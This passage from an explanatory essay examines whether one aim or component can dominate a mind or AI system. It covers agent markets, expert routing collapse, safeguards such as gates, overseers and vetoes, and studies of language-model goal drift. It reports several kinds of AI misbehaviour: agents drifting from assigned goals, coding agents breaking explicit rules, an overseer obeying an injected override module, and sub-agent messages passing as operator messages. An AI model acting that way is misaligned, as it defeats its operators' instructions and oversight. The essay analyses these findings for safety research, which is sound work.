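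The same method learned to straighten images of handwritten digits by choosing two movements from a set of six. A separate program then recognised about 93 per cent of the digits. In the 2021 experiments, the method adapted up to 13.9 times as efficiently as a standard learning method when one decision in a short sequence had to change. All of these tasks were small, and the researchers had defined the parts in advance.

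### Can one part still get rich?

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market from modern language models in *Economy of Minds*. Every agent uses the same model with different instructions. Each agent keeps a fixed bid and pays rent. The system removes an agent when its money runs out. A newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act.

On mathematics problems, agents that could each do only part of the job went from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 in the market's best run. A single agent that could attempt the whole problem scored 51.9, which was higher than the market's average of 43.9. On financial research, the market averaged 52.5 per cent and the single agent 45.0. The market's average fell to 48.0 without the auction, and to 26.0 when failed agents were no longer replaced with new variants. Much of the benefit seems to have come from replacing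 agents rather than from the bidding.

Qi and colleagues prove that an agent which keeps bidding more than its action earns will eventually go bankrupt, if the same situation keeps coming up and its payoffs don't drift. But that may take too long. If Work has saved 3,000 and loses 3 for every hour it keeps control, it can stay in control for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which is longer than anyone can go without sleep.

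Wealth can also keep a better agent out. In the Hayek machine, if an agent's action is worth 7 but it has only 2 to spend, it loses to a richer agent that bids 3. The current owner of the world can also outbid everyone at no immediate cost, because it pays itself. It gives up the income from a sale, but a rich agent might afford that for a long time.

In the language-model market, wealth did gather in agents that repeatedly helped produce record results, but that may only mean that the best agents were leading. Qi and colleagues tested for a takeover in the financial market by adding a generalist agent with access to every tool. The generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. This is encouraging, but it was only one experiment, and the generalist was not especially good at its job.

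A group of agents is harder to bankrupt than a single agent because when its members overpay one another, the money stays in the group. Qi and colleagues conclude that such a cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders, and that it could become a monopoly. Limiting each family's wealth would help only if someone could recognise the family, which again requires identifying copies.

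Rent creates a different danger because it removes agents that seldom act. A fear of cars, for example, may earn nothing for months before it saves someone's life. A market for a whole mind would need to protect such parts from bankruptcy.

More basically, all the agents in these markets earn their money from the same reward, so they compete over how to finish a puzzle, not whether to. In a market among Hunger, Sleep and Work, someone would still have to decide how much a meal, a night's rest and a finished report should pay, and an efficient market would bankrupt Sleep if rest paid nothing.

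### When a router picks favourites

Engineers face a related problem in large language models, many of which use a design called mixture of experts. In these models, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. This lets a model have more capacity without running every expert for each token.

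During training, the router may start sending more inputs to a few experts. Those experts then get more training, so they improve, and the router selects them even more often. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this routing collapse and distinguishes it from the practical problem of overloading some computers while others sit idle.

A neglected expert can take a long time to recover. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that the less likely the router is to choose an expert, the more slowly training can change that probability, even if the expert would do better. In a simplified case with two experts, starting with a tenth of the probability makes recovery take about ten times as long. In another simplified model, where the experts keep learning too, the router never ends up excluding an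 expert completely, but it may neglect one for a long time.

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the model's training. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, apart from a constant that sets its strength:

penalty = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives, and P is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and an even load, every f and P is ¼, so the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the shares and probabilities are both 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the penalty is 1.2.

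The formula uses probabilities as well as shares because training can smoothly adjust a probability but not a share, which is a count. The larger an expert's share, the more the penalty pushes its probability down.

A strong penalty can make the model worse at its main task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes this to a conflict between balancing the experts and letting them specialise. Some kinds of text may need certain experts more often. The penalty can also affect the router, which stores a list of numbers for each expert and compares it with each token. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that these lists were nearly three times as similar to one another under the penalty as under a method that adjusts the router's choices directly.

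### Adjusting the router instead

That method gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes how the bias changes. After each training step, it goes up by a small fixed amount if the expert received less than its fair share of tokens, and down by the same amount if the expert received more.

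Suppose a busy expert scores 0.60 for some token and an underused one scores 0.58. If each step lowers the busy expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the other's by the same amount, the gap closes by 0.002 a step, and after eleven steps the router prefers the underused expert for that token. The biases affect only which experts the router chooses. It then combines their outputs according to their original scores. Gradient descent doesn't adjust the biases, so an expert can't learn to raise its own.

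Recent models rarely rely on this rule alone. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a design that drops the penalty for whole batches of text but keeps a small one within each sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same approach, but found that routing could still become unstable late in training. Beam's developers thought constant adjustments were making the router overreact to unusual text, so they gradually made the adjustments smaller after an initial period, which made routing significantly more stable.

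### Equal load is not equal power

Experts have no separate goals. Training adjusts all of them to help the same model predict text, and an expert gains nothing when the router chooses it. Routing collapse therefore wastes capacity, but it doesn't put one aim in control of the others. It resembles a takeover only in that a small early lead can grow until the other experts have little chance to catch up.

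An even load is also weak evidence of even influence. Four experts could each process a quarter of the tokens while one of them handled every "yes" and "no". Switching off each expert in turn would reveal that expert's greater influence, which token counts don't measure.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three trained models on questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine fields. Groups of two to five experts received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's weight, and they were largely the same experts across fields. These groups seemed to handle sentence structure and reasoning, while the other experts supplied knowledge of particular subjects. Wang and colleagues suspect that forcing an even load works against how such models naturally organise themselves, but they didn't train new models to test this. They also took most of their measurements at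 the last token of a question, while balancing applies to all the tokens in training, so a model could have an even load overall and still depend on a few experts at the moment it answers.

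## Can the rules be protected from the parts they govern?

Every safeguard described so far needs a part of the mind to enforce it. A quota needs a part that counts hours, and a vote needs one that counts the ballots and acts on the result. The enforcing part might come to dominate the others, as Robin's censor did, or another part might learn to control it. A second enforcer could watch the first, but it would need to be watched too.

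A designer can try to end this regress in four ways: by making rules that no part can change, by giving the enforcer very narrow powers, by letting several parts veto a decision, or by making the parts depend on one another so that each defends what it needs. Engineers have recently tried most of these with language models. Their systems consist of separate programs that exchange messages, so an engineer can cut the link between two of them by deleting some code. Parts of one brain or trained network may share cells or numbers, so these systems are only an analogue of parts in one mind.

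### Rules that no part can change

A fixed rule has no aims and can't learn, so no other part can train it to favor one side. *Springdrift*, by Brady (2026), describes a program that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks, with a lasting memory, an email account and several specialist sub-agents. A safety gate scores what the agent is about to do. It rates how bad the problem is on each of several features, such as whether an email reveals passwords, multiplies each rating by the feature's importance, adds the results, and divides by the largest possible total. For the email sub-agent, a score above 0.30 means the action needs changes, and a score above 0.50 means it is rejected. In one worked example, an email full of internal web addresses and technical details scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, and the gate rejects it.

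Springdrift also estimates how much pressure the agent is under. One reading, labelled desperation, rises when tools fail and rises fastest when the gate keeps rejecting finished replies. Earlier designs let these readings adjust the gate's thresholds. Brady removed the connection, arguing that an agent under pressure is more likely to take shortcuts and needs a stricter gate. If pressure had raised the rejection threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, the email above would not have been rejected outright. The agent could also have loosened the gate by having enough replies rejected.

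A fixed rule has the drawback that the agent can't correct it when it goes wrong. On 5 April 2026, a bug made the gate reject every reply, including single words, and desperation rose from 0 to 80 per cent in two cycles of activity. The agent correctly identified the gate as the cause in its log but had no way to adjust it, and nothing worked until the human operator fixed the bug. If the agent had been able to override the gate during the fault, it could also have done so when the gate was working properly.

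Fixed thresholds don't protect the information that reaches the gate. During the same trial, a flaw let messages from sub-agents arrive through the operator's channel, so the main agent mistook them for messages from the operator, which get lighter checks. A part could therefore have gained influence without changing any rule. Sub-agents can now report only by returning a result.

One component of Springdrift settles conflicts between norms by a fixed ranking. Brady tested it on all 7,056 possible pairs, and it always gave the same answer to the same conflict. Being able to test every case is an advantage of simple rules, since nobody can test a learning part on everything it might meet. But a language model supplies many of the scores this component uses, and those scores can be wrong.

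The evidence for the whole design comes from one copy of the program, with one operator, over 23 days. The gate issued a rejection or required changes in 37 per cent of 4,835 evaluations, partly because its settings were still changing. Brady didn't compare the design with a version that had the pressure readings connected, so the case for separating them rests on argument rather than experiment.

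### Overseers with narrow powers

If applying a rule takes judgement, the designer can limit what the judge can do. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built an overseer that checks another agent's plans before they run. Users pick sets of rules, called constitutions, for things like a vegan diet or material suitable for schools, and set how strictly each applies, from 1 to 5. A further set, the universal ethical floor, applies whatever the user picks. The overseer can allow a plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. People can read and edit its rules, whereas Robin's superego was supposed to stay hidden.

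On two collections of harmful requests, the overseer cut harm scores by up to 98.3 per cent, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused every request in one harmful set. An overseer that refused everything, harmful or not, would do the same, so that result means little without the rate at which the overseer blocks harmless plans. The requests also came from outside the system, so they tested whether it would help a user do harm, not whether one component could gain control of another.

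An informal trial by Watson and colleagues came closer to testing the regress. They added a module to a constitution, instructing the overseer to ignore requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The overseer complied at first, but after repeated attempts it began to treat the instruction as suspicious and refused. When the researchers edited the ethical floor to allow such overrides, it complied at once, which meant that whoever could edit the floor could control the overseer.

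Edward Chang's *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (2025) follows the model of a government and divides the overseer's job between two components, Dike and Eris. A language model supplies the knowledge and writes the text, Dike sets the standards, and Eris challenges Dike's decisions and interprets them in context. Dike rates a text's emotional tone on a scale, perhaps with seven levels from despair to joy, and administrators decide which levels are acceptable. If a text falls outside those levels, Dike proposes a revision, the two components debate it, and the text changes according to what they agree.

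A conference poster, Chang's *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, gives an example. One component, Dike, flags a sentence saying that it is normal for men to greet each other with a kiss on both cheeks. Another, Eris, points out that the user is in France, and the sentence stays, with a note about the custom. The setting for how combative the debate should be starts at 90 per cent and falls by a fifth each round until it is below 10 per cent, which takes ten rounds unless the debate reaches its time limit first. Because the components become more conciliatory on a fixed schedule, their final agreement is weak evidence that Dike has answered Eris's objections.

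Chang tested the framework on 9,700 love letters and reports that 5 per cent of cases went to a human. The experiments measure how well the system recognises and adjusts emotional language, not whether one branch could dominate the others. The branches' powers also overlap more than their names suggest. Dike both sets standards for texts and rewrites them, while GPT-4 both writes the sample letters at each level and labels their emotions, so a bias in GPT-4 could affect the standards from the start. Real branches of government also have officials who want to keep their own powers, but nothing in Chang's design gives Dike or Eris a reason to resist if another branch takes over their work.

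### How many vetoes?

If several parts each have a veto, an intruder has to get past all of them, but any one of them can also block a good decision.

Suppose the parts of the invented person can propose changes to the weights in the decision rule. Some proposals are takeovers, such as Work cutting Sleep's weight to zero, and others are useful repairs. Each guard vetoes 80 per cent of takeovers but also, by mistake, 10 per cent of repairs. If the guards' mistakes are independent, these are the results:

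| Guards with a veto | Takeovers that succeed | Repairs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 35% |

The first few vetoes prevent most takeovers. Each guard added after that prevents almost no more, but still blocks a tenth of the remaining repairs. With ten guards, the person is safe from Work but nearly unable to correct anything. As in Wentworth's committee, the vetoes would also protect a part that already had too much weight before the guards were added.

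Requiring two objections instead of one works much better in this example. With five guards, 0.7 per cent of takeovers and 92 per cent of repairs succeed. Both results are better than with three guards who can each veto a change. Requiring two objections also stops one part from blocking every change by itself. But it assumes every guard is equally likely to notice a takeover. If a change would hurt only Sleep, Sleep may be the only part that objects, and its objection would fail.

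The arithmetic also depends on the guards making different mistakes. If they all miss the same tenth of takeover attempts, at least that tenth will succeed, however many guards there are. This is a good reason to build guards in different ways, though parts that developed in the same brain or were trained in the same network may well miss the same attempts.

### A team of rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Isotopes AI uses vetoes in a financial analysis system with more than fifty language-model agents. Planners decide what to do and what would count as success, and a person approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Critics then check the code, the charts and the final result, and each can reject work within its own area. The writers can't approve their own work, and the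 writers and critics run on models from different companies so that they are less likely to share mistakes.

When critics reject work, they send it back for another attempt. Of 522 sessions, 130 passed the first time and 351 passed after critics had sent something back, which gives the reported success rate of 92.1 per cent. Users rejected the results of the other 41. In the sessions that needed more than one attempt, retries accounted for 38.6 per cent of the cost and 21.8 per cent of the working time.

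In a smaller comparison, a single model found the right discrepancy in a set of invoices in 6 of 10 trials, and the team did so in 18 of 20. Asking the single model to check its own work made its results worse. In three of five trials where it had been right, it changed to a wrong answer. The samples are small, but the results support the idea that a part shouldn't be the only judge of its own work.

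The larger test provides less evidence about vetoes than it seems to. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues counted every session in which a critic stepped in as containing an error, and they couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work. A false alarm followed by a retry would therefore count as a success for the critics. All the work was financial, and the researchers were evaluating their own company's product. The critics never disagreed, because each one judged something different, so the test didn't show what happens when two vetoes conflict. The system refers such conflicts to a person.

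Retries reduce paralysis because a useful repair that the guards refuse once can still pass later. With three guards in the earlier example, a useful repair would need about 1.4 attempts on average. But retries also give a takeover more chances. If the guards judge each attempt afresh, a takeover with a 0.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 7.7 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would keeping a record of what the guards have already refused.

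### Parts that need one another

Mutual dependence needs no special enforcer, because each part resists changes that would take away something it uses. Robin became stable this way after Brian copied the older parts of his brain into it.

On the invented person's bad day, Work protected only three of the usual eight hours of sleep, because it depended on only those three. If Work found a drug that let the person work well on one hour, it would have no reason to protect the other two.

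Dependence can also give a part too much power. If every other part needs Hunger and nothing can replace it, Hunger can hold out for more than its share, like the part that won a better bargain by making disagreement harmful. Backups for Hunger's job would weaken that threat, but they would also weaken the protection Hunger gets from being needed.

None of the four systems really tests this arrangement. The financial team's writers need the critics' approval to release anything, but only because the system's designers required it. The writers would release more work without the critics, so they have no reason to defend them.

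### A bet about cake

Even if nobody can change the rules, the rules themselves may end up giving one part nearly all the control. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine that acts for two parties with different wants and beliefs. He asked which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

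*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

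The same thing happens over a series of observations. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and the first party gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2:

| Observations so far | First party's weight | Second party's weight |
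|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

Each observation multiplies the ratio between the weights by four, so after three observations the ratio is 64 to 1. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs, but here it also determines how much each party's wishes count. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

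Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. One party believed that the agent's moves always worked, while the other believed that they failed a fifth of the time. Each party wanted the agent to reach a different goal. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second party's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned round and went to the first party's goal.

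In a world where the agent could slip, it slipped on its first move. The first party had been too confident and had given a slip a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero. The party could never recover, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero.

These two demonstrations used a tiny world and an agent that calculated its policy from beliefs the researchers supplied. They show that the formula behaves as the theorem implies, but not that the parts of a brain or a trained network ever make such an agreement.

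### Takeover or agreement?

The party with 98.5 per cent of the weight would show most of the signs of dominance described at the start. It wins nearly every conflict, and removing the other party would change almost nothing. But it has no power over the rule. Both parties accepted the formula before they knew who would win, and the loser regains weight if it starts to predict better, unless its weight has reached zero. If the parties are two people who understood the bet and agreed to it, the imbalance seems to be the agreement working as intended.

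A party that loses its bet may no longer want to keep the agreement. Desai and colleagues measured how the losing party would rate its prospects as the agent moved, and found that the rating dropped sharply when the agent turned towards the other goal. They write that such parties "may be tempted to end cooperation" at that point. Critch and Russell likewise say that the agreement helps only if the parties will still honour it once their bets are settled. The losing part of a mind can't leave, but it might still cause trouble.

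The case for calling it a fair agreement is also weaker inside a mind because how well a part predicts has little to do with how much its aim matters. The part that wants sleep might forecast tomorrow's events badly, but the person still needs to rest. Critch points out that mixing facts and values like this is usually considered a mistake, but that it might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question. A person whose ambitious part had won a series of such bets could sincerely conclude that ambition had been right all along.

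A part might also influence what the person observes. Critch's formula gives no credit for predicting the agent's own actions, but if Work keeps the person at the office, most of what happens will be things Work predicts well. Work would then gain weight from being in charge, which would give it more control and let it gain still more weight. If this happened, the agreement would look much more like a takeover, even if every calculation were correct.

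The parts might not report their beliefs honestly. One NIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) thought the rule would discourage cheating, because a party gains weight by supplying an accurate model. Critch is more cautious because the machine also uses each party's beliefs to work out how much a decision will help that party. A party might therefore misstate its beliefs to make its stakes look larger.

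Another reviewer doubted that people would want a Pareto-optimal agreement, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient but lopsided one. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee fairness. As Critch says, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal.

### What a guaranteed minimum would cost

A designer could set a minimum weight for each party. The cake example shows the drawback, although Critch doesn't discuss such minimums. If Alice has weight r, giving her the whole cake is worth 30r to the robot, and splitting it is always worth 20, so the robot gives her all of it when r is more than two-thirds.

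Once the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight rises to 90 per cent. A guaranteed minimum of 20 per cent for Bob would lower it to 80 per cent, but Alice would still get the whole cake, so the minimum would not change the outcome. If the minimum were more than a third, the robot would split every cake. Alice and Bob would each be certain of getting 20, about a quarter less than the 27 they would otherwise expect.

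They could also guarantee amounts of cake instead of weights. Suppose they share many cakes, split every second one and bet on the rest. Each expects an average of 23.5 points per cake, and someone who loses every bet still averages 10. Each point guaranteed to the loser lowers the expected average by 0.35 points for both of them.

These losses exist only by the parties' own estimates. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 between them, but a whole cake is worth only 30 to whoever gets it, while splitting it is worth 40 in total. If Alice is right about the colours, Bob's true average from the bet is 3. An outsider who added up their results would say that the guarantee leaves them better off together by 10 per cake.

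A minimum weight also helps the machine adapt when circumstances change. After ten observations like those in the table, the first party's weight is about a million times the second's, and the second would have to predict better ten times in a row to draw level. If the machine had kept the second party's weight from falling below 10 per cent throughout, two such observations would put it ahead, with 64 per cent of the weight. The minimum would also have kept the party on the frozen lake from losing all its influence after one mistake. The drawback is that the machine would react more readily to a couple of misleading observations.

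The machine must also be unable to remove the guaranteed minimum. If it could vote on removing it using the weights from the table, the first party's wish to remove the minimum would count 64 times as much as the second party's wish to keep it.

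## Do language models show one aim or persona taking over?

In Critch's machine, each party's weight is a number that an engineer can look up. A language model is one large network trained to predict text. It has no list of parties and their weights, and no part of its code is labeled "Hunger" or "Work".

One claim is that a language model told to balance several aims may end up pursuing only one of them. This is a claim about behaviour, and a fairly simple test can check it. It is easy to confuse with the claim that a model contains several personas, meaning consistent characters with their own tone and apparent aims, and that these compete to control what it writes. A model could end up pursuing only one aim without containing any personas.

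### Feeding one goal forever

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep several things in balance over a long period. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were given four simple tasks in plain text. At each step the model received the current amounts and the reward for its last action, and replied with how much to consume or harvest. Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

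| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Both often pushed one far past its target |
| Harvest two goods, each with diminishing returns | Both often harvested only one |
| Harvest food that regrows | One model took too little, the other too much |

In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini had let quantity B rise 287 units above its target by step 28. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. B finished almost 11,000 units too high, while quantity A was only 3 units from its own target. The model had stopped treating B's target as a limit, and because the two quantities didn't compete, the excess B neither helped A nor came at its expense.

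The harvesting task did involve competition, because the model could take only ten units per step in total. These are some of the steps from one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's trials:

| Step | Harvest of A and B | Total A | Total B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 6 | 123 | 137 |
| 5 | 6 and 4 | 134 | 146 |
| 7 | 8 and 2 | 149 | 151 |
| 9 | 9 and 1 | 167 | 153 |
| 11 | 10 and 0 | 186 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 and 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

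The shift towards A was sensible at first, since B was ahead. By step 7 the totals were almost equal, and the model should have gone back to an even split. Instead it kept shifting towards A and gave B nothing for the last 90 steps. If each good's value were the square root of its total, as in the earlier example of dividing ten units of time, the final totals would be worth 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split. One more unit of B would have been worth about 2.6 times as much as one more of A.

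Telling the models explicitly to balance the two goods helped a lot, but it didn't always work. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, switched entirely to B within six steps, and finished with 125 of A and 1,105 of B.

It is hard to tell how common these failures were. The first version of *BioBlue* prints extracts from failed trials but no total scores, although the raw data are public. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the problem, because a model may favour A in one trial and B in another. For example, averaging the two harvesting trials above gives about 600 units of A and 630 of B, which looks well balanced. But a count of the trials in which one goal ended up neglected would avoid this and be more useful to readers than the extracts.

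### Habit or preference?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
- When a task confuses them, they may fall back on maximising, which is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning.
- Their training may have added up separate rewards without diminishing returns, so that they never learned why neglecting one goal is costly.
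- Long, repetitive tasks may push their internal state towards something like human stress or boredom.

Copying seems to explain the overfeeding trial best. The amounts rose by five at a time, which continued a pattern in the model's earlier answers but served no goal in the task, and the reward shown to the model got worse as B moved further from its target. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, though it leaves open why only the tasks with several goals triggered the copying.

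None of these explanations requires one part that wants A and another that wants B. The two goals were only labels in the instructions, and the favoured one varied between trials, so this looks more like a habit forming than a lasting drive taking control.

Both models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. *BioBlue* is therefore good evidence that this failure can happen, but weak evidence about current models.

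Pihlakas and colleagues also point to *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course, often into loops from which it rarely recovered. The failures showed no clear link to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) filled up. *BioBlue*'s failures began long before the window was full, so a full window probably doesn't explain either result.

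### A temporary goal that stays

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In one form, which closely resembles the takeover by Work, a goal that was useful for a while still controls what the agent does after the reason for it has gone.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using a simulated investment firm. In the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before anything else, they told each model to manage the firm's shares either to reduce carbon emissions or to maximise profit. No share served both goals. They measured drift by comparing the model's investments with those it made when nothing pushed it off course. If it normally put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares and now put in only 60 per cent, its drift score was 0.2.

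In some runs, emails and news stories encouraged the model to pursue the other goal but didn't order it to switch. All the models drifted when the system prompt only stated the assigned goal, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. But that instruction tells the model to ignore everything else, so it doesn't help a designer who wants to balance two goals.

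In other runs, the system prompt told the model to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer a model had pursued profit, the more it tended to keep doing so when it was supposed to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its instructions almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Models that drifted were more likely to keep the high-emission shares they already had than to buy new ones.

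Arike and colleagues tried to find out why the models drifted by changing the text they were given. When they replaced the profit-seeking steps with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. In another test, they kept the messages to the model but replaced its earlier replies with random text. Drift then grew with the number of meaningless replies, which we would expect if the models were copying what they seemed to have done before. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

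### Newer models and borrowed habits

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the pressure used in the original test, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The older GPT-4o mini was the only model tested that still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes and generally made them worse. Models that reason at length before answering did better, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in this mode often identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the transcript was longer and included a change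 of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently did so within ten steps.

This counts against the idea that one part of the model had seized control. A newer model had not taken the earlier steps, so no part of it could have grown stronger during them. It picked up the wrong goal by reading the record of those steps. A person who takes over a colleague's half-finished project may continue its mistakes for a similar reason.

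The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the model was told to put insured patients first but received messages urging it to go by medical need. When newer models continued from a record of earlier drift from the assigned goal, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing shares. They used only five or ten runs for each test, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

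### Instructions against trained values

Values that a model acquires in training are more like lasting parts than a habit picked up in one conversation is, because they are in the network before the task begins. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) set such values against explicit instructions. Three programming agents, based on GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, worked through twelve requests under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to pass on customer records without anonymising them. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments arguing against the rule.

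GPT-5 mini followed a rule to expose customer records when there were no comments arguing for privacy, but broke it nearly every time when there were. When the rule was to protect the records and the comments argued against privacy, it almost never broke the rule. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar difference. In another test, the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, and by the ninth request GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite pattern on privacy, protecting the records when told to until comments persuaded it to expose them.

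The pattern suggests that some trained values have more influence than others, and that repeated reminders add to that influence. This is closer to one drive outweighing another than anything in the share-trading tests. But one of the strongest comments was a compliance notice that banned the practice. It said that outside auditors had found a critical problem and that the company could face major fines. A careful employee who read such a notice might also stop following the old rule. Saebo and colleagues count stopping as a violation, and acknowledge that their constraints are somewhat contrived.

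*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for telling drift from good judgement. An agent that rightly changes its priorities because of new intelligence can look much like one that is following a mistaken reading of its orders. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these are at an early stage.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall task. In one example, an agent has to find an actress's name and then use it to answer a question. It finds the name in its first search but then searches three more times for information about the same film. In another, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones, which makes a team of agents repeatedly revise work that doesn't need it.

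The proposed remedy is a separate model that watches the work and occasionally steps in. Without special training, this supervisor raised a single agent's average score on seven sets of questions by only 1.84 points, and it made a team of agents worse. After training, it raised the single agent's score by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task, and the team's by 5.34. Outside correction can therefore help, but we can't tell from these gains how much of the trouble was drift, since a good suggestion would also help an agent that was on course but stuck.

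### Hidden parts as probabilities

All these experiments measure how models behave. Lee and colleagues instead ask what it would mean for a network to have competing parts inside it. Their model of coalitions treats each part as a set of probabilities. They score outcomes by the logarithm of the probability a part gives them, because training a language model largely means raising the logarithm of the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next.

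With only two outcomes, two different parts can't both raise their expected scores by joining a whole. Suppose one part gives outcome A a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 60. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights and rescaling the result gives about 79 per cent. The second part gains because A, the outcome it favours, has become more likely. The first part also favours A, but loses because A has become less likely than the 90 per cent it started with. The combined probability always lies between the two parts' probabilities, so both can't gain.

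A third outcome makes room for agreement:

| | A | B | C | Part 1's expected score | Part 2's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.540 | |
| Part 2 alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | | −0.540 |
| Plain average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.805 | −0.805 |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.509 | −0.509 |

To get Part 1's score in the last row, one multiplies each of the whole's probabilities by the logarithm of Part 1's own probability for that outcome, and adds the results:

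0.902 × ln 0.80 + 0.049 × ln 0.19 + 0.049 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.509

Multiplying the two parts' probabilities gives a low probability to any outcome that either part rates very unlikely. B and C therefore lose probability to the outcome both parts favour. Averaging works like picking one part at random to choose the outcome, so the result is sometimes C, which Part 2 favours and Part 1 does not.

### Copies and imaginary parts

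The model also covers copying, which let Robin's priority manager get around its cap. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a part doesn't change the whole, provided the pieces share the original part's weight and multiply back together to give its probabilities. If Part 1 in the table becomes two identical copies with half its weight each, the whole still gives A a probability of 90.2 per cent.

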